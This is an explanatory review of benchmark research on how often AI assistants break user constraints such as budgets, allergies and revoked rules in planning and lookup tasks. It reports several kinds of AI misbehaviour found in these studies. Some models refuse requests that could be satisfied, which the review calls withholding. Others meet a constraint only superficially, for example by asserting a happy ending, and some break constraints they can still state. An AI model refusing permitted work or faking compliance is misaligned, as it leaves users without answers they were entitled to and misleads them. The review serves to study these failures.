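# How often AI assistants break users' constraints in planning and information-seeking tasks

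## What a user constraint is and how a failure is counted

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini use large language models to answer requests in ordinary language. People ask them to plan trips and meals, look things up, and suggest places to eat or stay. These requests usually include user constraints, which are conditions the user sets on the answer beyond the task itself, such as a budget, a nut allergy, a train to catch, or no spoilers past season four. A violation is an answer that breaks a constraint still in force. If a user writes "actually, forget the parking," an assistant that then ignores parking has not committed a violation. To measure how often violations happen, researchers mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a rule for scoring the answers.

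Adding constraints one at a time makes it easier to see how they differ from the task. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start with a request for five film recommendations, then ask for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The task stays the same while the set of acceptable answers shrinks. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) formally defines an instruction as a task description *x* and a set of constraints *C* = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ}, and a model follows the instruction only if its output meets every constraint. If an assistant answers the last film request with five real Chinese films, one of them from 1994, it has done the task but broken a constraint.

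### Strict or flexible, objective or subjective

*ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws on the search logs of a Chinese map platform, includes a worked example that shows most of what can go wrong. The user wants a nearby restaurant that is open now and has parking. It must be quiet, and ideally it would also be family-friendly and cost around ¥60 a person.

Of these six constraints, four (nearby, open now, parking, quiet) are strict, meaning an answer must meet all of them to be acceptable. The other two are flexible. The user would accept a shortfall on them in exchange for something better, but would want to be told about it.

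Constraints also differ in how they can be checked. Those on opening hours, parking, distance and average spending are objective, because they can be checked against recorded information. "Quiet" and "family-friendly" are subjective, because they need a judgement, which Zhang and colleagues make from customer reviews. Whether a constraint is strict doesn't determine whether it is objective. In the restaurant request, "must be quiet" is strict but subjective, while "around ¥60" is flexible but objective.

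Suppose the assistant has two candidates. The first is near, open and family-friendly, has parking and costs ¥60 a head, but it is noisy. The second is quiet and meets the other constraints except price. It costs ¥80 a head, and the assistant says so. Each restaurant meets five of the six constraints, but only the second is acceptable, because the constraint it misses is flexible and the assistant disclosed the miss. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues apply, the second restaurant would be unacceptable if the assistant hadn't mentioned the price. Even a restaurant that is quiet would be unacceptable if the assistant had no review or other evidence to support that.

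Constraints are harder to label as strict or flexible than as objective or subjective. Human reviewers checked the labels on 133 constraints from the benchmark and disagreed with 14 of the strict/flexible labels, about one in ten, and 3 of the objective/subjective ones. This difference seems plausible because strictness depends on what the user would accept, which the wording of a request only partly shows, while objectivity depends on whether the relevant fact is on record.

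Users may not know which of their wishes are firm until they see the options. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. One parent browsing "kid-friendly" restaurants ruled one out after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to, so a loose wish became a firm exclusion. Another traveller ticked "nature" in a planning tool and got beaches, which he did not consider nature. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that benchmark requests, which separate "must" from "prefer", are clearer than much of what people really type.

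### Four meanings of "hard" and "soft"

Most of the literature uses "hard" and "soft" for what the previous paragraphs called "strict" and "flexible", but it also uses those two words for at least three other things.

The oldest sense of "constraint" comes from constraint programming, a branch of computing in which the programmer states the conditions on a solution and a solver searches for one. A hard constraint is mandatory, and a soft constraint is a preference. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with cooking for someone with a gluten sensitivity, where avoiding gluten is a strict rule but the choice between spaghetti, linguine and penne is open.

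Researchers who train models to follow instructions often use "hard" and "soft" to describe how a constraint can be checked, not how much the user cares about it. In *IFDECORATOR* (2025), "exactly 100 words" is hard because a script can count words, and an emotional tone is soft because a person has to judge it. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between valid JSON (a data format) and an encouraging tone.

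Lee and colleagues combine the two senses. Their system lets users mark each rule as hard or soft according to how firmly they mean it. It checks hard rules with formal model checking, which examines every possible behaviour of a plan for violations of a logical rule. It sends soft rules to a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's output meets a condition. This division suits a rule such as "a worker can only take one shift at a time", but it works badly for "must be quiet", because the user means the rule strictly and no logical formula can determine whether a dining room is quiet.

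A third sense separates what the user stated from what the user left unsaid. In *TravelPlanner*, a test of multi-day itineraries, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish "hard constraints", which the user states (a budget, no flights, a type of room), from unstated "commonsense" constraints, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice. A plan that breaks any commonsense constraint also fails overall. *Trip+* (2026) draws a similar line and treats a budget as hard only when the user states a cap, not when the traveller's profile gives a price range. *WorldTravel* (2026) instead treats workable timing as hard, and price calculation and hotel choice as soft. The three benchmarks therefore classify constraints on money differently.

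In the fourth sense the words do not describe constraints at all. Jiang and colleagues report a Hard Satisfaction Rate, which gives credit only when every constraint in a request holds, and a Soft Satisfaction Rate, which averages over the constraints. (There is arguably a fifth sense too: Xie and colleagues also call their most difficult requests "hard".)

Two conditions from the restaurant request show how much confusion this can cause:

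| What "hard" or "soft" refers to | "Must be quiet" | "Around ¥60 a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory or preferred | hard | soft |
| Checkable by code or needing judgement | soft | hard |
| Stated by the user or implied | hard | hard |
| All-or-nothing or average scoring | does not apply | does not apply |

A finding that models "do worse on soft constraints" could mean that they neglect preferences, misjudge tone and atmosphere, or miss what users leave unsaid. The terms "strict" and "flexible" have only the first of the four senses, and "objective" and "subjective" have only the second.

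### Two rates from the same answers

Suppose a benchmark has *m* requests, and request *i* has *nᵢ* constraints. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to request *i* satisfies its *j*-th constraint and 0 if it does not. The per-constraint rate is the share of all individual constraints that hold:

$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i}$$

The all-constraints rate is the share of requests in which every constraint holds at once:

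$$\text{all-constraints rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single miss reduces the whole request to zero.

If an assistant writes three travel plans with four constraints each, and the plans satisfy 4, 3 and 3 of them, then ten of the twelve constraints hold and the per-constraint rate is 83%. Only one of the three plans satisfies all its constraints, so the all-constraints rate is 33%. The corresponding failure rates are 17% of constraints and 67% of plans.

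The gap between the two rates depends on how the misses are spread across plans. If the three plans had satisfied 4, 4 and 2 constraints, the per-constraint rate would still be 83%, but the all-constraints rate would double to 67%, because both misses would be in one plan. Some models concentrate their misses more than others, so the two rates can rank models differently. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with up to twelve constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on the all-constraints rate and eleventh on the per-constraint rate.

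If each constraint holds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* hold with probability *pⁿ*, so the chance of meeting every constraint falls as more are added. In an early test, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed for its itineraries, and it passed 80.4% of the individual commonsense checks. If the eight checks were independent and equally difficult, about 17.5% of plans (0.804⁸) would pass all of them. The actual share was 17.2%. The close match is partly luck, since the eight rules differ a great deal in difficulty, but it shows that a model can pass 80% of individual checks while about five in six of its plans fail at least one.

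Both rates have drawbacks. The per-constraint rate can be high even when a response is unusable, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, missing one critical constraint can be enough to make it so. This is true of an allergy or a last train. The per-constraint rate also rises when a benchmark includes constraints that any model would meet. The all-constraints rate counts a ¥20 overshoot the same as a nut in the cake, and it falls as requests include more constraints, even if the model handles each one as well as before. Anyone comparing all-constraints rates from two benchmarks needs to know how many constraints each request had.

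There are two ways to calculate the per-constraint rate. Xie and colleagues pool all constraints, as in the formula above. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of Chinese-language instructions, calculates the rate within each request and then averages over requests. The two results are equal when every request has the same number of constraints, but can differ widely otherwise. If one request has nine constraints, all satisfied, and another has a single constraint, broken, pooling gives 90% and averaging by request gives 50%.

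### Rules that take account of priority

Both restaurants score five out of six on the first basic rate and zero on the second, so neither rate separates them. Separating them requires a rule that accounts for which constraints matter most.

*CFBench* has such a rule. It divides constraints into primary and secondary ones, and an answer that misses any primary constraint fails. Otherwise, the answer scores 0.5 + 0.5*A*, where *A* is the share of secondary constraints it satisfies, and passes if the score is above 0.8. It must therefore satisfy more than 60% of the secondary constraints. If the restaurant request's strict constraints count as primary and its flexible ones as secondary, the noisy place fails because it misses a primary constraint. The quiet place satisfies one of two secondary constraints, so it scores 0.75 and also fails.

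Under the rule in *ATLAS-Bench*, the quiet restaurant is acceptable because the assistant disclosed the price. The price constraint still counts as missed, so the benchmark's constraint satisfaction rate credits that answer with five constraints out of six. The noisy restaurant also meets five constraints but gets no credit for them, because an unacceptable recommendation scores zero on this measure.

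| Scoring rule | Noisy, ¥60 | Quiet, ¥80, price disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint rate | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All-constraints rate | 0 | 0 |
| Priority rule in *CFBench* | fail | fail |
| Verdict in *ATLAS-Bench* | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Constraint satisfaction rate in *ATLAS-Bench* | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The choice of rule changes real scores by similar amounts. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 satisfied 83% of constraints on CFBench (averaged by request), satisfied every constraint in 61% of requests, and scored 70% under the priority rule. Its failure rate on this benchmark is therefore 17%, 39% or 30%, depending on the rule. Someone who reads only that "GPT-4.1 fails 30% of the time" cannot tell whether that is a share of constraints or of requests, or whether a missed preference counted as a failure.

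### Violating and withholding

Counting violations alone misses the opposite error, withholding, in which the assistant refuses or leaves out something the user was entitled to. An assistant that never recommends anything, for example, will never violate a request for a quiet restaurant. If a user asks about a television series and wants no spoilers, giving away the ending is a violation, while declining to say which other shows the lead actors have been in, to avoid spoilers, is withholding.

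Some sources count opposite errors together. In a pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a "guardrail violation" means either releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Readers can't tell from a single count whether an application needs to be stricter or more lenient.

An assistant is sometimes right to recommend nothing. If a user insists on a restaurant that is open now and every restaurant in range is closed, the assistant should say that none qualifies. Benchmark designers therefore need to establish which requests can be satisfied before they count a missing recommendation as a failure.

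The treatment of empty answers also affects the score, and in *ATLAS-Bench* it is enough to reverse a ranking. The constraint satisfaction rate excludes empty answers. A second measure, the success rate, covers only requests that have an answer and is the share for which the assistant returned at least one acceptable recommendation, so an empty answer counts as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had the highest constraint satisfaction rate of the 14 model configurations, 71.5%, but a success rate of only 67.3%. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had a constraint satisfaction rate of 56.9% and a success rate of 85.3%. Luna gave an average of 1.25 recommendations per request and GLM-5.3 gave about three. Giving more recommendations helps on the success rate because one acceptable recommendation in a list of up to ten is enough, although the user still has to work out which one it is.

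## Controlled tests in which code checks every constraint

Tests that use only constraints a script can check, such as word counts or forbidden letters, give exact, repeatable scores. They also let researchers add constraints one at a time while keeping the rest of the task much the same.

The best-known early example is IFEval, from 2023. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning AI at least three times (Kutomanov, *Instruction Capacity*, 2026). Most prompts carry only one or two constraints, and leading models now score close to the maximum (Xu, Chen and colleagues, *ComplexIF*, 2026). A successor, IFBench, adds 58 new types of constraint, partly because models had become better at IFEval's particular constraints than at constraints in general. The highest IFBench score listed by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, is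 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Ai2, the research institute that publishes IFBench, says progress has been slow partly because AI companies put more training effort into coding and tool use, and gains there rarely carry over to following instructions.

### One to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva built the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE) to measure what happens as constraints accumulate. Each request combines a topic with one to twelve of 36 types of constraint. A request with four constraints might ask for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A script checks every constraint without a judge model. Fifteen models answered the requests, producing 369,753 checks. The figures below exclude the roughly 15% of checks that come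 from deliberately impossible requests.

With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they met about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of requests. With twelve, the two rates were 29% and 1.4%. The average per-constraint rate for requests with *k* constraints closely follows a simple curve:

$$\text{per-constraint rate} \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

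Each added constraint therefore lowers the average model's rate by 7.8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to requests with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points. Individual models fit their own curves less closely, and ten of the 15 did better at twelve constraints than their curves predicted. The all-constraints rate falls much faster, by about 31% with each added constraint.

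Vasileva also recorded the number of constraints at which each model starts to fail more than half of its requests. The last column below gives the largest number before that point.

| Model | Success with one constraint | Per-constraint rate with eight | Most constraints before failing over half of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 5 |
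| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 2 |

Seven of the other eight models managed one constraint, but Kimi K2.6 failed more than half of its requests even with one. Success in half of requests is a low standard for an assistant. Thirteen of the 15 models failed more than one request in ten with a single constraint.

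The ranking partly reflects the test's settings. Vasileva let Claude Opus 4.7 produce up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), but limited the other models to 4,096. Under the lower limit, Claude ranked tenth instead of second. Models also had to put their final answer between tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 47% of its responses, so the script often scored its working notes along with the answer, and those responses tended to fail many constraints at once. This helps explain why Gemini ranked so much higher on the all-constraints rate than on the per-constraint rate.

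Some failures were withholding rather than violations, because the model refused a request that could be satisfied. These refusals made up about half of the failures on satisfiable requests for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and under 1% for the Llama models.

The scripts make mistakes too. In an earlier version of the test with 30 constraint types, Vasileva found scoring errors in 10.2% of the recorded failures. For example, a model might write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note saying it had avoided "j", which the script counted as a violation. Scoring only the text between the tags removed most of these errors. Some remain in the current version, where about 27% of the sampled failures on an ordering puzzle were correct answers in a format the script couldn't read. The scripts also pass some responses wrongly. On a constraint about including blocks of code,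 82% of the passes were empty blocks. Such errors can badly distort the rate for one type of constraint, but they are unlikely to explain a decline that appears in all 15 models.

Xu and colleagues found a similar decline in a test that spreads constraints from IFBench over a conversation. The 14 models they tested met every constraint in 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of all tasks. Unlike in CSE, the share of individual constraints met did not fall as constraints were added, staying between 33% and 40%. This may be because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight attempts. Tasks with three constraints would fail that filter more often, so those that remained may contain easier constraints.

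Neither test includes any GPT-6 model, so current systems may handle more constraints than the models tested. Performance can differ a lot within one model family, as GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro shows.

### Which constraints fail first

The number of constraints a model can handle depends heavily on what they are. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, lists of rules for swapping one word for another in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. That is far more rules than any model in CSE could manage, though making 95% of replacements correctly is a different standard from meeting every constraint in a request.

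In CSE, adding constraints to a request reduces success most for structural constraints, such as an exact number of words or paragraphs. Each added constraint lowers their success rate by about 7% of what it was when they appeared alone. The drop is about half as large for lexical constraints, which govern the words and letters that appear. Over all requests, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but met a requirement never to use the same word twice only 28% of the time.

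Vasileva suggests that the key factor is how long a model has to keep track of a constraint. Including the word "solar" takes one decision, while never repeating a word means checking each new word against everything already written. Models often come close to meeting constraints of the second kind. Responses to the no-repetition rule averaged 79% on a scale that gives partial credit, so the models seem to understand the rule but break it at some point. Across the 36 constraint types, a larger gap between partial credit and full success was associated with a faster decline.

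Avoiding a letter does not fit this explanation well. It also requires attention to every word and has one of the largest gaps, but its success rate in requests with eight or more constraints was still 95% of its rate when it was the only constraint. Violations also tend to come early, with 71% of the genuine ones in the first fifth of the response. If models were gradually losing track of the rule, one would expect more violations later.

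### Are the failures independent?

Some combinations of constraints might be especially hard because the constraints interfere with one another. To test this, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraint types. Zero means that failing one constraint doesn't help predict whether the model will fail the other, and one means that the model always fails them together. She calculated the correlations separately for each model and number of constraints, because otherwise weak models and requests with many constraints would make all failures look related.

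The average correlation was 0.067, and more than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with four sentences breaks both a rule that the first letters of the sentences must spell "DREAM" and a rule requiring exactly five sentences. The correlation between these two types of constraint was 0.50. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the rate of meeting all constraints is roughly the product of the rates for the individual constraints.

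The averages seem to contradict this. If each of eight constraints held 41% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold in 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%, of requests. All eight actually held in 5.7% of requests, about 70 times as often.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over models whose rates differ widely. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 has a per-constraint rate of 80.2%, and 0.802⁸ is 17%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate is 12.1%, and the same calculation gives almost zero. Averaging the results for all 15 models gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that.

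Differences between constraint types have a similar effect. Suppose half of a model's requests have eight easy constraints, each met 70% of the time, and the other half have eight hard ones, each met 12% of the time. The average rate is still 41%, but the model meets all eight constraints in 5.8% of the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones, or 2.9% of requests overall. Real requests mix easy and hard constraints, so the effect is smaller than in this example, but some requests still have much easier constraints than others.

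These two kinds of spread probably do not account for everything. Vasileva also multiplied the success rates of the particular constraints in each request, but for requests with eight constraints, the predicted success rate was still about four points too low. Some events, such as a refusal or a missing answer tag, make the whole response fail. Small correlations between constraints can also have a large combined effect. If each of eight constraints held 41% of the time and every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the chance of meeting all eight would be about 0.5% under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), six times the chance if the constraints were independent.

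The same thing happens within single models, where differences between models can't be the cause. In requests with six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of requests, but it did so in at least half. Claude Opus 4.7 would have met all the constraints in 33% of requests with five, but it also did so in at least half. Xu and colleagues found that every model succeeded more often than independence would predict, by an average of three points with two constraints and six points with three. They attribute this to some tasks being hard whatever the constraint. Every model failed on the same 36% of the tasks they analysed.

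It is therefore fair to call most pairs of constraints "nearly independent", but not all the constraints in a request taken together. Multiplying a published average rate will probably overestimate how often an assistant will fail a long request.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva tested three possible remedies, each on three models. The first, having the model write a plan before its answer, made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same output allowance. The size of the allowance mattered more. With a larger allowance and no plan, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from handling two constraints to four.

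This fits with Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5 27B. When they switched on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, its all-constraints rate rose from 22.3% to 37.6% and its output grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Letting a model draft and check its work may help more than telling it to plan, although Xu and colleagues did not test the two separately.

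Vasileva's second remedy was to show the model its own answer and ask the model to check and revise it. This raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change the rate for Claude Opus 4.7.

The third was to let the model try five times and count a success if any attempt met every constraint. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, at least one of the five would succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The largest gains, between 22 and 24 points, were less than half of what independent attempts would give, because models tended to fail the same requests each time. Retrying also works only if something can identify the successful attempt. A script can do that for word counts, but a traveller with five itineraries would have to check the prices and opening times in each.

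### Obeying the rule but giving a worse answer

A model can also obey a constraint but do the task less well. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 questions, first normally and then under trivial rules such as avoiding commas or the word "the". The models usually obeyed, but judge models that compared the two answers side by side rated the constrained ones 14–48% less comprehensive, depending on the model and the judge. Ten human raters who did not know which answer was which found similar losses of 17%, 27% and 47% in the three models they assessed.

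In a smaller check, the shortened answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals. Ordinary style rules had similar effects. When told to leave out openers such as "Certainly!", Qwen-2.5-7B cut its answers from 448 words to 113 on average.

The three models tested kept more of the original length when they wrote freely first and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the". They kept 59%, 91% and 96%, compared with 13%, 52% and 49% when they had to obey the rule from the start. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models can follow the rule but plan badly under it. However, they also told the models to keep the rewritten answer comprehensive, which may account for some of the recovery, and they measured its length rather than its quality. Most of the seven models are small, and all are older than the leading models in CSE, so current assistants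 may lose less.

A model can also satisfy a constraint only superficially. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is asked for a story with a happy ending and just adds a sentence saying that the story ends happily. To detect this in *UNSPECIFIC*, they asked models for news articles that met 39 constraints each, and had a judge model check both the article and a summary a quarter as long. GPT-5 Mini's articles satisfied 78.2% of the constraints, but the summaries satisfied only 46.5%. Not all of this drop comes from superficial compliance, because even a good summary leaves out details that the user wanted.

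### From word counts to budgets and allergies

Artificial constraints help isolate how the number of constraints affects failure rates. The models in CSE had nothing to look up, and the constraints in each ordinary request were compatible, but most models still failed more than half of requests with three constraints. A trip planner has to satisfy several constraints at once and also find accurate information, so its failures probably increase with the number of constraints too.

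The rates themselves don't apply to planning and information-seeking tasks. People often give budgets but rarely ask for an essay that never repeats a word, so models have probably been trained much less on such rules. Vasileva describes twelve constraints as a stress test and estimates that real applications usually combine two to six.

A script can check that the prices in an answer add up to less than a £500 budget, but not that the prices are right. Allergies are even harder to check. Avoiding a forbidden word was among the easiest constraints in CSE, but a satay recipe that lists "groundnut paste" would pass a ban on the word "peanut". To respect an allergy, the assistant has to identify which ingredients contain the allergen, and a test of wording doesn't measure that.

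Real constraints also compete in ways that these mostly do not. Vasileva's generator discards combinations of constraints that cannot all be met. With twelve constraints, it discards about 98% of the combinations it draws. A traveller can usually get both a low budget and a central hotel, but each makes the other harder to find. The weak correlations in CSE are therefore little evidence of whether an assistant that keeps to the budget will choose a hotel an hour outside the city.

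## Simulated conversations in which constraints must last or change

People often plan over several messages instead of stating all their constraints in one request. Someone looking for a restaurant might start with "somewhere quiet, and vegetarian", then write "my friend cancelled, so it needn't be vegetarian", and mention only after seeing the suggestions that they can't manage stairs. The assistant has to keep applying "quiet" throughout the conversation, stop applying "vegetarian", and revise its earlier suggestions to avoid stairs.

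Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, separates breaking a constraint that is still in force from continuing to follow one that has lapsed. An assistant that lists only vegetarian restaurants after the user has dropped that requirement breaks no current constraint, but it withholds options from the user. Misreading a change can also cause violations. "Skip the parking just this once" suspends a constraint without revoking it, so an assistant that drops parking for good will wrongly ignore it in the next request.

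It is often impossible to tell whether an assistant is still following a rule that the user has withdrawn. If a user withdraws the rule "do not use the first person", the assistant's next answer may lack "I" because of the old rule or because the answer didn't need the word. Rules that only forbid something made up 37.8% of the lapsed constraints in Yang's simulated conversations, and Yang leaves them out of the count. Many planning constraints only forbid something, such as no nuts, no flights and no stairs. Tests of revocation therefore mostly use rules that visibly change the answer.

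### Keeping a constraint for fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models on 1,400 conversations with 50 user messages each. They drew the constraints from real chats and removed those that were trivial, subjective or rarely applicable. The remaining constraints govern form and style, for example "All responses must be snarky" or "Don't use any pronouns". A language model wrote the questions to suit 200 invented people. An answer succeeds if a judge model rates it as meeting every constraint in force at that turn.

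| How the constraints arrive | Average drop in success, turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% drop is partly because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But even once both groups had three, the models did worse when the constraints had been introduced one at a time than when they had been introduced together.

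When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, average success returned to its level at turn 1, then often fell faster than before. Models can therefore follow a new constraint even in a long conversation, but they seem to follow it less often as the message that stated it gets further back. These scores don't show whether the models also kept following the old constraint.

Some models may have lost the constraint because Canaverde and colleagues cut off the start of conversations that exceeded a model's input limit. This can't explain the 27% drop in the mixed condition, where every constraint in force appeared within the previous 15 turns. The judge model rejected 98.8% of answers written to break a constraint but accepted only 88.3% of those written to meet one. If its errors were independent across constraints, an answer that met three constraints would pass only 69% of the time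 (0.883³). The success rates with three constraints are therefore probably too low, but the judge's errors don't explain why those rates fell over the conversation.

### Dropping a constraint the user has revoked

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured both of the errors Yang describes in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The simulated user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or an answer all in capitals, and sometimes leaves a topic and returns to it later. At most three rules apply at once, and code checks whether the assistant follows them.

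The model, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters, from 2024), met 88.7% of active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. It still followed revoked rules on 11% of the turns after a change, counting only rules that answers rarely satisfy by chance. In 27.5% of conversations, it neither broke an active rule nor followed a revoked one.

Asking the model to write down the current rules before each answer made it perform worse. It met 59% of active rules instead of 79%, followed revoked rules on 16% of turns instead of 11%, and completed only 8.8% of conversations without an error. Its lists were correct 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others and never recorded a revocation. When Varshney and Yadav supplied a correct list of the active rules, the model met 89% of them. But when the list also included the revoked rules under a "do not follow" heading, the model followed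 revoked rules three times as often as it had with no list.

After being trained to keep the list, the model wrote an exactly correct list on 92% of turns in familiar kinds of conversation, but it followed revoked rules more than twice as often as before. It followed them less often than it originally had only after further training on pairs of answers in which one followed a revoked rule and the other did not.

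Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and stronger models seem to handle revocation much better. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tested models on programming tasks in which the user demands several extra helper functions and then withdraws one demand. Qwen3-8B, another small model, still wrote the unwanted function 1.1% of the time after two demands, 23.8% after five and 40.3% after eight. Two larger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in 600 and 594 attempts, which suggests a true rate of at most about 0.5%. Zhu's scripts contain only the user's messages. Real conversations may be harder because they also contain the model's earlier answers, written under the old rule, which the model may imitate.

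Zhu also found that a one-sentence note recording the withdrawal lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Varshney and Yadav's finding that naming withdrawn rules backfires, though the models, tasks and wording all differ. A note that gave a positive replacement for the old demand lowered the rate more, to 4.7%.

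*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) reports a small audit of whether models follow outdated rules. It covered seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only the conversation to go on, the models followed a revoked or replaced rule in 1 of 35 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 15%. They followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases when an inserted reminder still contained it, but never when the reminder was updated.

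For current models, then, outdated records may be a bigger risk than the conversation itself. An assistant that saves "vegetarian" to a user's profile and adds it to every later request could keep applying it after the user changes their mind.

### Stating a constraint and then breaking it

Zhu and Yuan's main experiment tests whether models that break a constraint have lost track of it. Each conversation sets one constraint, continues with related questions that don't repeat it, and tests it at one of five points between turns 3 and 12. To succeed, an answer must satisfy both the constraint and the immediate request. The seven models succeeded in 91% of 875 tests, with rates ranging from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

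For each of the 79 failures, the researchers copied the conversation up to just before the failed answer and asked the model to list its current instructions. In 70 cases (88.6%), the model stated the constraint it had failed to apply. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was similar among the other models, at 27 of 32 (84.4%). In one example, GPT-5.4 recommended headphones costing $349 eight turns after being told to keep to products under $50.

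Average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Most of the problem was therefore present by turn 3, and long conversations can't be assumed to have caused these failures. In a longer check without Gemini, the six other models met 94.4% of constraints at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. All five failures on numerical constraints at turn 50 involved counting something within the answer, which is hard for models even in a single request.

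The split between remembering and obeying a constraint is also less certain than the 88.6% figure implies. In a follow-up with ten tests per model, Gemini never stated the constraint, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes refused to state a constraint it was following. The paper's breakdown by type of constraint is unreliable because the figures in its text and main table disagree, but both place factual details among the easiest to keep and conditional rules among the hardest.

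### Constraints that appear only when a plan breaks them

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model learns the user's constraints late. The model gets one of 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit, without being told any constraints. At the middle level of difficulty, about 20 hidden constraints concern the home (such as "there is no iron") and about 22 concern the user (such as a worry about tools that generate high heat). The model proposes a plan, a judge model looks for violations, and a simulated user complains about them. The model then revises its plan.

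A model can't reasonably be expected to follow a constraint that nobody has mentioned, so it is more informative to count how often the model breaks a constraint again after a complaint. For each task, Liu and colleagues add up these repeated violations over all turns. Suppose the model suggests a hair dryer and the user objects to the heat. If the next plan uses a steamer and the one after that uses a hot pan, that counts as two repeated violations.

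The count misses some repeated violations of user constraints. When a plan breaks both user and home constraints, the simulated user mentions only the home constraints, and a repeated violation counts only if the user mentions it. For example, if the second plan uses heat again and calls for a steamer that the house doesn't have, the user complains only about the steamer, and the repeated use of heat isn't counted.

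Even so, the ten models averaged 0.50 repeated violations of user constraints per task and 0.30 of constraints about the home. GPT-5 had the fewest for user constraints, at 0.195, or roughly one for every five tasks. Because one task can contribute several repeated violations, an average of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the tasks had one.

Most models eventually found a plan that broke no constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91.2% of tasks and GPT-5 in 89.6%. Their success rates were only 34.5% and 67.8%, because a successful plan also had to score at least 4 out of 5 on qualities such as safety and feasibility. GPT-5's success rate was the highest of the ten models. When these two models failed, their plans usually met every constraint but scored too low on those qualities.

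At every turn, Liu and colleagues gave four models a list of all the constraints disclosed so far. This typically made the models 5–15% better at finding valid plans, but it improved overall success by less than 3% for three of the four. Keeping track of late constraints is therefore only part of the difficulty. The model also has to find a different method that still works.

### An allergy mentioned four messages earlier

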